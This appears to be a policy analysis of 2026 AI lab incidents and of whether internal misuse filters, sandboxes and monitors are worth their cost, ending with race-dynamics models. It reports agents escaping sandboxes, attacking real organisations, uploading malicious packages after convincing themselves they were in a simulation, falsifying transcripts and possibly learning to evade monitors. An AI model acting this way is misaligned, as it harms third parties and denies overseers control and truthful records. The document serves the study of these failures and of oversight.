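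METR estimates that agents falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its monitors read. If that is right, the agents' dishonesty doesn't explain why OpenAI missed the attack, because the company already had records it could have checked.

### The September escape

OpenAI paused training for two weeks after the attack and strengthened its sandboxes and monitoring, including by making more use of AI models to monitor other models. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the new protections add about 20% to the computing needed for parts of training.

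An agent escaped again on 20 September. According to Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, this was the first escape OpenAI had reported since announcing the improvements. The agent's task was unrelated to hacking. It had to work out who wrote a blog post, according to 机器之心's *OpenAI又停训了* (2026), a Chinese news account. When its search tool didn't turn up the answer, it reached the internet without permission and asked a public chatbot questions.

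A misuse filter would probably have made little difference, because asking who wrote a blog post is not dangerous. OpenAI attributed the escape to a gap in the sandbox's network restrictions.

Monitoring worked better than it had in July. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that monitoring flagged the breach in 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the run continued for another two and a half hours. Under the procedure OpenAI had described in August, staff who can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes should pause the activity. 机器之心 adds that the monitors had underrated some earlier attempts of the same kind, and that one of the monitors didn't cover this training environment.

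OpenAI stopped running its most capable models. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, quotes the company as saying it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that the company restarted after tightening security and barring internet access while its frontier models train, so its main remedy was better containment.

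Condon also describes OpenAI agents that exceeded their instructions over the summer while searching US government websites. In one case they took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. A filter that looks for attack code isn't designed to stop that. Kahn reports that in other incidents agents leaked private images from ChatGPT users, which could do harm without any hacking.

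### Anthropic's July incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic found six in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems, grouped them into three incidents, and disclosed them on 30 July. In each test, the model had to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of information.

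Claude had internet access by mistake. Anthropic was using a test environment from an outside firm, Irregular, and the two companies had misunderstood each other about whether it was closed. Anthropic had told Claude in its instructions that it had no internet access. The connection was open, so no model had to break out of the environment to reach the internet.

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. Across four runs, it took credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of real data. In every run it eventually recognised that the system was real, but it never stopped because of this.

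Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry, where it was available for about an hour. Fifteen real systems ran it, including one that belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get into more of the company's infrastructure. Early in the run, it had reasoned that on the real internet this would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026.

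The third model, an unreleased research prototype, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped on its own after working out that the company was real. Because this was the newest of the three models, Anthropic sees some reason for optimism, but it warns that three uncontrolled cases can't establish a trend.

The review was also incomplete. SecurityWeek reports that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into another organisation's system during a test in January 2026. Anthropic had missed a batch of transcripts, and found them in August while collecting material for METR, which was investigating the incidents.

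Checking the network connection before each test would have prevented all three July incidents. Live monitoring could have cut them short, but Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts afterwards. The earliest break-in happened in April, and the company didn't find it until 24 July. The safeguards Anthropic had left off would probably have stopped the attacks too, but they would have ruined the tests.

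### The British test with open internet access

On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet. According to Anthropic, the institute had deliberately given the model internet access and run it without cyber safeguards.

OpenAI's models were also involved in incidents during the institute's tests. OpenAI says the institute left internet access on so that agents could find their own tools and work in conditions closer to a real attacker's. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports a total of 19 unsanctioned actions by the two companies' models.

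The institute had chosen to leave the connection open, so the sandbox wasn't faulty in the way Irregular's was. Closing the connection would have prevented the harm but made the test less realistic. The cyber filter would have interfered with the measurement, as it would have in the other hacking tests. The remaining safeguards are clear limits in the instructions and a live monitor that can end a run when an agent exceeds them.

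This case is a problem for relying on containment alone, because some tests need a connection to the outside world. The evaluator then has to trust either the model or the monitor. Anthropic now handles such tests case by case. Before an outside partner tests an unreleased model with internet access, Anthropic and the partner will work out whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of bounds.

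### Filters or containment

The table sets out how each safeguard bears on the four main cases.

| Incident | Was internet access intended? | Misuse filter | Monitoring | Sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July (Hugging Face) | No | Would probably have stopped the attack, and the test with it | Gave early warnings, but staff let the test continue | A secure one would have prevented the attack |
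| OpenAI, September | No | Unlikely to have helped | Flagged the agent quickly, but the automatic shutdown failed | A secure one would have prevented the escape |
| Anthropic, disclosed 30 July | No, the connection was open by mistake | Would probably have stopped the attacks, and the tests with them | Mostly came after the event | A closed connection would have prevented the attacks |
| UK institute, August | Yes | Would probably have blocked attacks, but distorted the test | A live monitor could have ended the runs | A closed connection would have prevented the harm, at a cost in realism |

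The incidents are weak evidence against switching off the cyber filter in a hacking test, which has to run without it, but much stronger evidence against assuming that the test is sealed. In three of the four cases, the people running the test wrongly believed it was sealed.

Lowering the filter makes a sandbox failure more dangerous. Six break-ins in 141,006 runs is about one in 23,500, so a company that ran 100,000 such tests would expect about four break-ins. The true rate could be higher because the first review missed some transcripts. Anthropic admits that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. When that configuration was wrong, there was no filter or live monitor as a backup.

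The incidents count against lowering the cyber filter for ordinary research, because agents seldom trigger it unless they are doing cyber work. A company that exempts all its internal agents gains almost nothing and gives up a protection that would probably have stopped the July attacks. None of the incidents involved weapons advice, so they don't bear on whether to lower the weapons filter.

But leaving the cyber filter on wouldn't be enough. The September agent's task and its questions to the chatbot were both harmless. Only a restriction on where it could connect, or a monitor that could stop it, would have dealt with the problem.

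### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic's August statement attributes the July and UK incidents to poor operational security and two faults in the models. One is motivated reasoning, in which a model convinces itself of a belief that lets it continue. The other is recklessness, or willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. The company paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models and briefly paused its own tests.

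Its most useful change is a new classifier that monitors tests as they run. If a model aggressively probes its environment, tries to leave it or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. Unlike the misuse filter, this classifier can stay on during a hacking test, because it allows attacks on the assigned target. A company that uses one can therefore measure the model and still have something to stop it.

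Anthropic also moved its riskiest internal hacking tests to stronger sandboxes and searched the transcripts of recent internal tests. In tests that used its sandbox tooling, it found no case of a model breaking through the boundary to reach forbidden outside resources. It did find that models had exploited faulty settings in some sandboxes, but this did not compromise any outside system.

If a model loses rewards in training only when a monitor catches it, it may learn to evade the monitor. Anthropic says it modified the classifier for training to avoid encouraging this. It paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks while it built the new version, and as of 31 August, some were still waiting for a manual review or a further update.

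These measures came late, even though Anthropic had started a large security programme in April. The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing connections by default. Anthropic says it overlooked evaluations in this work, especially those run by outside firms.

The company also had trouble with human review. Its automated checks flagged faulty training tasks, but reviewers wrongly dismissed some of the flags. OpenAI's on-call staff made a similar mistake on 27 June when they dismissed an alarm and let the test continue. A rule that stops the run first and lets people discuss the alarm afterwards would avoid this, but it would cause more interruptions.

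Anthropic's concern extends beyond tests that ask for hacking. In October it published a further report, on unintended actions its models took in internal use. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies.

### Whether newer models behave better

The best counter-evidence comes from Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic introduced in November 2026. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, a Help Net Security article, describes tests in which Anthropic weakened the sandbox to see whether the model would take advantage. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5.

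That is a large improvement for a single agent, but companies run many at once. If five agents act independently in conditions like those of the test, the formula used earlier for hijacked accounts gives about a 92% chance that at least one goes beyond what it is allowed to do for Mythos 5, and 15% for Mythos 5.2. With fifty agents, the chance for Mythos 5.2 rises to 79%. The rate in everyday work should be much lower, because most tasks don't come with a deliberately weakened sandbox. But the Hugging Face agents encouraged one another, so assuming that agents act independently may understate the risk.

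The 3.1% may also be unreliable. Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion that it was in a test more often than other recent Claude models, and Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. The UK AI Security Institute similarly reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a pre-release version of the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases in its test.

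A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that the model suspects a test in a share s of the scenarios and behaves perfectly whenever it does. All its failures then come from the remaining scenarios, where the failure rate is

r = 3.1% / (1 − s).

If the model is suspicious half the time, r is 6.2%. If it is suspicious 96% of the time, r is 78%, which is worse than Mythos 5's overall 39%. The 78% is a worst case. The 96% comes from a different test, and a model can suspect a test without changing what it does. Mythos 5 may also have behaved better when it was suspicious, in which case its 39% is too low as well. But the range of possible values for r is so wide that the 3.1% can't justify removing a sandbox or a monitor.

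Suspecting that it is in a test could even make a model more dangerous. Mythos 5 went ahead with its attack in the July incident because it had decided that nothing around it was real. A model that often thinks it is in a test might behave carefully to impress the testers, or recklessly because it thinks nobody can get hurt. Testers need to know which is happening, and they can't tell from a low overall failure rate.

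Outside review has so far done little to settle whether the models can be trusted without filters. METR's October review of Anthropic's misalignment assessment, by Jurkovic and colleagues, relied on the company's own text. The reviewers could examine its reasoning but couldn't search the underlying records for incidents the text left out. The January break-in shows why that access matters, because Anthropic itself had overlooked the transcripts.

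METR has proposed a more demanding process, according to The Decoder, in which AI companies would log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, asking what motives drove the model and how training and deployment produced them. Ideally, independent researchers would do this work. They would need access to the model as well as its transcripts to rerun an incident with one safeguard switched on at a time.

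## How much research time is at stake

Lowering filters is worth some risk only if it saves researchers a useful amount of time. Companies have published many large figures for how much AI speeds up their research, but these measure the gain from using AI models at all. To measure the gain from removing filters, a company would have to give similar researchers the same model, turn the filter off for half of them, and compare how much each group got done. The main published figures from Anthropic and OpenAI don't make that comparison, so the time lost to filters has to be roughly estimated.

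### The speed-up at Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence is METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for eleven weeks. According to Bot Mutiny, they interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. They also saw forecasts for a future model. They didn't try the unreleased models themselves, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that they didn't ask to.

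Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

The public evidence is mostly AECI, Anthropic's index of benchmark scores. METR found a 1.9-fold speed-up in AECI, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 that covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of them fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from other developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's progress had also been fairly slow for a period before late 2025, which may make the later speed-up look bigger than it was.

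METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the increase. If the pace doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times its earlier level. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. It thinks other factors mattered a lot in late 2025, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest. Another said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try far more.

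Staff reported a much larger effect in informal Slack polls, estimating on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Research may also speed up by less than individual work does, because someone who sets up an experiment in an hour instead of a day may still wait a week for the training run, and the idea being tested may still be bad.

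Counts of code have a similar problem. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers each contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they once had, and warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, nevertheless argues that coding agents alone more than doubled what a researcher at Anthropic gets done. Others at METR disagree. A simple model shows what the dispute turns on. If coding has weight s in research output, everything else stays the same and the code is as good as before, then

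speed-up = 8^s.

A weight of one third gives a speed-up of 2, and a weight of one half gives 2.8. If half of the code is padding, useful code rose only fourfold, and the same weights give 1.6 and 2. So the estimated speed-up depends on the quality of the code, which a count of lines doesn't measure.

Readers can't check METR's conclusion for themselves and have to rely on its judgement. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR states that the redactions removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic's reason, that the details could speed up other developers, is sensible. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, lists the redactions among the assessment's important limitations but still thinks the central finding is significant.

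The assessment doesn't establish how much of the faster research is safety research, which matters because supporters of lower filters often say that filters hold back safety research in particular. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing between safety and making models more capable, but Anthropic dropped that check midway, before METR reached a conclusion.

### What Anthropic said in August

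The public version of Anthropic's August Risk Report had given a lower figure for the speed-up, "not yet by a factor of 2". The company watches for "a doubling of the pace of progress beyond pre-AI-acceleration rates" as an early warning that AI may be starting to improve itself. According to SiliconANGLE, Anthropic reported that it hadn't reached that point but was less confident of this than before.

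METR also read the private version, in which Anthropic was less certain that the speed-up was below 2. Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and it thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

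In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by Mowshowitz, says it looks to her as if Anthropic has crossed the threshold.

The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far too small to measure, and Anthropic disclosed that its confidence had fallen. The criticism still has merit because Anthropic's public wording left out its own view that it might be over the threshold.

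METR (2026) also objected to the evidence in Anthropic's previous Risk Report. Its review, published in May, found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because a staff survey on model use had problems with its sample size, its framing and how finely its questions distinguished between answers. METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to surveys of this kind. The same caution applies when staff say that filters slow them down, because they will remember losing an afternoon to a classifier but may misjudge how often that happened.

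Getting a better model can matter much more than getting the same model with fewer filters. Model 2, Anthropic's internal model, is only 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5 on AECI, which thezvi takes to be about a month of progress. But on a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. A researcher who moves from Mythos 5 to Model 2 gets that improvement even if every weapons filter stays on.

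### Which tasks OpenAI's agents finish

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them, up from 23% in March.

Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that some researchers were spending $23,000 a day on agents.

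A success rate isn't a speed-up, because someone has to check the result and redo the failures. Suppose a task takes a person three hours, and checking an agent's attempt takes half an hour whether or not it worked. The average saving per task is

hours saved = 3 × (success rate) − 0.5.

| Tasks | Success rate | Hours saved per task |
|---|---|---|
| All two-to-four-hour tasks, March | 23% | 0.19 |
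| All two-to-four-hour tasks, October | 46% | 0.88 |
| Monitoring training runs | 79% | 1.87 |
| Code that serves models | 25% | 0.25 |

On these assumptions, doubling the success rate made agents more than four times as useful, because checking took just as long. The half hour is a guess, and it may be too low for hard tasks.

OpenAI's earlier *Research acceleration* (September 2026) gives more reason for caution. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had needed a person to step in at least once. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success and left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI's computing power had grown too. High-level planning was still a tiny share of what agents produced.

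Still, there are signs of real time savings. Several teams hold office hours for colleagues with broken experiments. Attendance fell during the year, and one team stopped holding them.

Filters probably have little to do with why agents do poorly at some tasks, since misuse classifiers seldom block ordinary code. If agents fail at three quarters of the work on serving models, it is probably because the work is hard.

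### What a filter costs a researcher

The time a researcher loses to wrong blocks in a day is

minutes lost = N × b × t,

where N is the number of requests, b is the share that the filter wrongly blocks, and t is the time each block costs in minutes. Take a researcher who makes 400 requests a day, of which the filter wrongly blocks 0.4%, and suppose that she needs ten minutes to reword each blocked request or find another way. She loses 1.6 requests and 16 minutes, about 3% of an eight-hour day. These inputs are illustrative, and the block rate is on the high side. At the 0.05% that Anthropic measured on customer traffic with its 2026 classifier, she would lose two minutes.

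Recovering even 16 minutes would hardly change estimates of research speed. If progress rose in proportion to researchers' working hours, the recovered time would raise a twofold speed-up to about 2.07, a small change compared with METR's uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3. That assumption is generous, because much of the progress depends on computing power.

Someone who works on dangerous biology or hacking loses far more time. If the filter blocks 30% of her 400 daily requests, that is 120 blocked requests. At ten minutes each, she would lose 20 hours a day. She can't work this way, so she will give up on the model or use a weaker one.

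There is a break-even point between these two people. Suppose that the model doubles what a researcher gets done, so that over 400 requests it saves her eight hours, or 1.2 minutes per request. Using it is worthwhile only while the minutes it saves exceed the minutes that blocks cost:

(1 − b) × 1.2 > b × 10.

This holds as long as b is below about 11%. The ordinary researcher's rate is far below that, but the specialist's is far above it, and the specialist loses the whole benefit of the model.

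Small losses can still add up across a large staff. Consider a company with 2,000 researchers, of whom 40 are specialists of this kind.

| Who gets the exemption | People | Time recovered per person per day | Total per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone else, if the filter wrongly blocks 0.4% | 1,960 | 16 minutes | 523 hours |
| Everyone else, if it wrongly blocks 0.05% | 1,960 | 2 minutes | 65 hours |
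| Specialists, at 30% | 40 | 8 hours' worth of work | 320 hours |

At the higher block rate, a general exemption saves more time in total than one for specialists, but it exempts 49 times as many accounts, which raises the risk of misuse or theft. Exempting a specialist recovers 30 times as much time as exempting an ordinary researcher. A specialist's account is also more dangerous in the wrong hands, because its owner knows more and asks about more harmful topics. Exempting specialists still saves more time relative to the risk, unless a specialist's account is at least about 30 times as dangerous as an ordinary researcher's.

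The company can also help everyone else more safely by improving the classifier. Cutting its error rate from 0.4% to 0.05% saves ordinary researchers 14 of the 16 minutes they lose, without exempting anyone from the filter.

Agents are the weakest part of this calculation. A person who hits a block rewords the request, but an agent working overnight may stop and waste the rest of the night. If an agent makes 200 requests in a run and the filter wrongly blocks each one with a probability of 0.4%, independently of the others, the chance of at least one block is

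1 − 0.996²⁰⁰ ≈ 55%.

At 0.05% it is about 10%. Those losses would be serious for a team that relies on long runs. In practice, wrong blocks cluster in a few subjects, so most runs would have none and a few would have many. A company can also pass a blocked request to a weaker model so that the run continues, as Anthropic does for customers of Fable 5.

The calculation covers filters for weapons and hacking. An AI company's engineers could lose far more than 16 minutes to a filter on AI development, like Fable 5's.

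Companies could replace these guesses with measurements fairly easily. A company could run a classifier silently on its researchers' traffic for a month and count how many harmless requests from each team it would have stopped. This would show which teams are near the break-even point. Measuring the time lost to each block is harder and would need a trial in which the filter blocks some researchers' requests.

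### Whether sandboxes and review cost more

A researcher might answer that working in sandboxes without internet access, waiting for permission, and reviewing agents' work could each take up more of the day than the occasional refusal from a misuse filter.

This is probably right. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. If reviewing an agent's work takes only 5% as long as the agent spent on it, each person has about 74 minutes of review a day, more than four times what the ordinary researcher loses to wrong blocks. Computing costs also support this. Fortune reported that OpenAI's protections after the Hugging Face attack added about 20% to the computing needed for parts of training. The newest misuse classifier adds less than 1% to the cost of running a model.

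OpenAI's September account also describes how tighter containment affected its research. On 20 July, after agents compromised its research systems, the company shut down the service that runs the closed environments used in training, then restored it with many more restrictions. Computing for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores, fell sharply while teams rearranged their work.

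On 7 August OpenAI found early signs that its Astra model might have critical hacking ability, and moved work on it to more secure environments. In the following week, the computing allocated to Astra-class models in these workloads fell by another 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the drop. If Astra-class models had been using an amount A and the others an amount B, then

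0.172 × B ≈ 0.85 × 0.592 × A,

so B was about 2.9 times A. Astra-class work had therefore taken up roughly a quarter of the total, and the total fell by only about 2%.

OpenAI concludes that researchers find other uses for the computers when new controls arrive. Progress may still slow, because researchers presumably put that computing into Astra thinking it was the best use, and an experiment on an older model may teach them less. The figures also cover only one week at one company.

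None of this supports lifting misuse filters, because a researcher exempt from the weapons classifier still has to wait for a sandbox and review her agents' work. To get those hours back, the company would have to loosen containment or monitoring, and the break-ins of summer 2026 happened where those were weak. Some of the review would be needed even if safety weren't a concern. When agents fail at more than half of the longer tasks, someone has to check their work before anyone builds on it.

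Weak containment also takes up research time. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks, or ten working days, on its latest models intended for deployment. By comparison, a researcher who loses 16 minutes a day to mistaken filter blocks loses about eight working days a year.

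## How competition bears on the choice

A company may lower its filters because it expects its rivals to lower theirs, even if all of them would be better off keeping the filters on. Whether that happens depends largely on how much lowering them speeds a company up.

### A two-company example

In this example, with illustrative numbers, two AI companies are racing and each expects a prize worth 50 points. A company that lowers its internal filters does research faster, which moves 15 points of expected prize from its rival to itself. But each time a company lowers its filters, it also makes a serious accident or theft more likely. This adds 10 points of expected harm for each company, since a disaster at one would bring public anger and new laws down on both.

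| | B keeps its filters | B lowers its filters |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps its filters** | 50 each | A gets 25, B gets 55 |
| **A lowers its filters** | A gets 55, B gets 25 | 30 each |

If B keeps its filters, A gets 55 points by lowering its own and 50 by keeping them. If B lowers its filters, A gets 30 by lowering and 25 by keeping. A is 5 points better off lowering in both cases, and so is B. Both therefore lower their filters, and each ends up with 30 instead of 50, because the gains in speed cancel out but the harms don't. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) uses the term for the companies' position.

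Now suppose that lowering wins only 5 points. A gets 45 by lowering alone, which is worse than 50. If B has already lowered its filters, A gets 30 by lowering and 35 by keeping. Keeping is better for each company whatever the other does, and the dilemma disappears. In general, if lowering wins a company g points and costs it h points in harm, its own result changes by

g − h,

regardless of what the rival chooses.

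The argument from competition depends on g, the actual gain in speed from removing a safeguard. The earlier estimate was that weapons and hacking filters take up at most about 3% of an ordinary researcher's day, so g is probably small for a general exemption from them. It is larger for specialists in dangerous subjects, and larger still for removing sandboxes and human review, which take up more of everyone's time. Two companies could therefore face a prisoner's dilemma over sandboxes and human review without facing one over the weapons classifier.

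Companies may also misjudge g. If both believe that lowering their filters gains 15 points when it really gains 5, both will lower them and end up with 30, although keeping them was in each company's own interest. A company could avoid this mistake without any agreement with its rival by measuring how much time its filters take up.

The example leaves out harm to everyone else. If the public also lost 100 points each time a company lowered its filters, the companies' calculation would be the same.

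### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a fuller model of this problem, in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

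Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. μ measures how much skill matters. When μ is large, skill mostly decides the race, so a team gains little by taking fewer safety precautions.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing its own safety level alone. Take first the case where nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

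s = μ / (e × n),

or at complete safety if that number is above 1.

If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take the most risk. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader's safety depends on Δ, its lead over the second team. The leader cuts its safety until the second team would gain nothing by undercutting it, which happens at

s = Δ / e.

With full enmity and a lead of 0.2, the leader's safety is only 0.2, so there is an 80% chance of disaster.

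The model's formulas give these overall chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Importance of skill (μ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

More enmity makes disaster more likely, and so do more teams in most cases. Surprisingly, knowledge of capabilities does too. In the first row, teams that know nothing about capabilities choose complete safety, because cutting corners isn't worth the risk in an average race. Once teams know them, a leader with a close rival cuts its safety. A leader with a long lead can't offset this with extra care, because its safety was already complete.

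In the last row, however, where skill matters little and enmity is moderate, teams are safer when they know everyone's capability than when each knows only its own. Adding teams can also reduce the risk when each knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. With enmity at 0.5 and μ at 6, the chance of disaster falls from 2.1% with two teams to 0.5% with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to beat four others than one.

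In Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, the dangerous knowledge is about capability, so the model doesn't justify secrecy about safeguards. Teams in the model can't check each other's precautions or make deals. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that agreements could move teams away from the equilibrium, and warn that secrecy can make the necessary trust harder to build. If an auditor told rivals only whether a company's filters were on, they would learn little about how close the race was.

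The model also has a single winner, and in it more safety always slows a team down. The second assumption is doubtful for containment, because weaker precautions can also cause delays. OpenAI lost two weeks of some of its training after its agents attacked Hugging Face.

### Where competition has weakened safeguards

Anthropic had committed to slow down or stop, whatever its rivals did, if it couldn't give enough assurance about the risks of its models. It removed that commitment in the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in February 2026. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces an October exchange about this between Nathan Calvin, who campaigns for AI safety laws, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Calvin listed the change among actions that made him ask what kind of company Anthropic was. He also complained that Anthropic had supplemented the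 policy with a weaker compliance framework, which had no binding provisions on internal deployment.

Amodei defended both as necessary for flexibility. He argued more broadly that Anthropic can raise standards across the industry much more effectively from the frontier than from behind it. In an essay quoted in Felstead's *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026), Anthropic warned that a unilateral pause "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that is missing. Anthropic also wrote that a slowdown that let the least cautious developers catch up could leave everyone less safe.

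That could be true, but any company can say it. As Felstead observes, each may believe it is more careful than its competitors and conclude that it should keep going. A promise to stop regardless of what rivals do is also most useful when stopping would hurt the company, so a promise dropped for that reason never did much. But this commitment was about slowing or stopping development, so we can't infer from its removal whether Anthropic lowered any filter for its staff.

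OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Under the framework's conditions, OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

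There is a reasonable case for such a clause when the risk is misuse by the public, because OpenAI's refusal to give dangerous help protects fewer people if anyone can already get that help from a rival's product. But a rival's careless release does not make OpenAI's own research agents safer, so it is a poor reason to loosen their sandboxes. OpenAI would also decide for itself whether the clause's conditions were met. And if several companies had similar clauses, one careless release could lower the standard at all of them.

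In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace. The statement is good evidence that employees feel this pressure, but it doesn't identify any safeguard that a company weakened because of it.

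### Where companies slowed down anyway

Competition hasn't prevented some expensive pauses. OpenAI paused part of its training in July 2026 after the Hugging Face attack, and paused its most capable models again in September after another agent escaped. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to adapt, according to Axios.

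OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, went further in a September essay, writing that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer (quoted in Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*). The article reports that AI executives and researchers increasingly want governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose limits on the whole field, because they don't think they can safely slow down alone. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra three days before Pachocki's essay appeared. A company in the two-company example would behave this way if it wanted everyone to keep their filters on but didn't want to be the only one doing so.

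Both of OpenAI's pauses followed failures, when an accident had already happened and continuing without changes could have led to another. They are therefore evidence that companies will slow down after a failure, but much weaker evidence that they will slow down before one. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the field needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" and not just ad hoc decisions, and that companies still seemed to lack serious preventative controls.

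Anthropic's recent delay is better evidence of caution before an incident. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. He said no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that make models more capable to safety-related projects.

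*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, six weeks would be half of it. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leading team cuts safety most when its rivals are this close.

The effect on dangerous capabilities may be far smaller. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. In the group's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, because the rest of Anthropic's research continues. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low.

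The two judgements are compatible, because a six-week delay to a model can mean six weeks of lost sales even if researchers are only a few days behind in what they know. A company can therefore make a commercially painful choice without slowing dangerous progress much. The delay is also weaker evidence that Anthropic would give up research speed.

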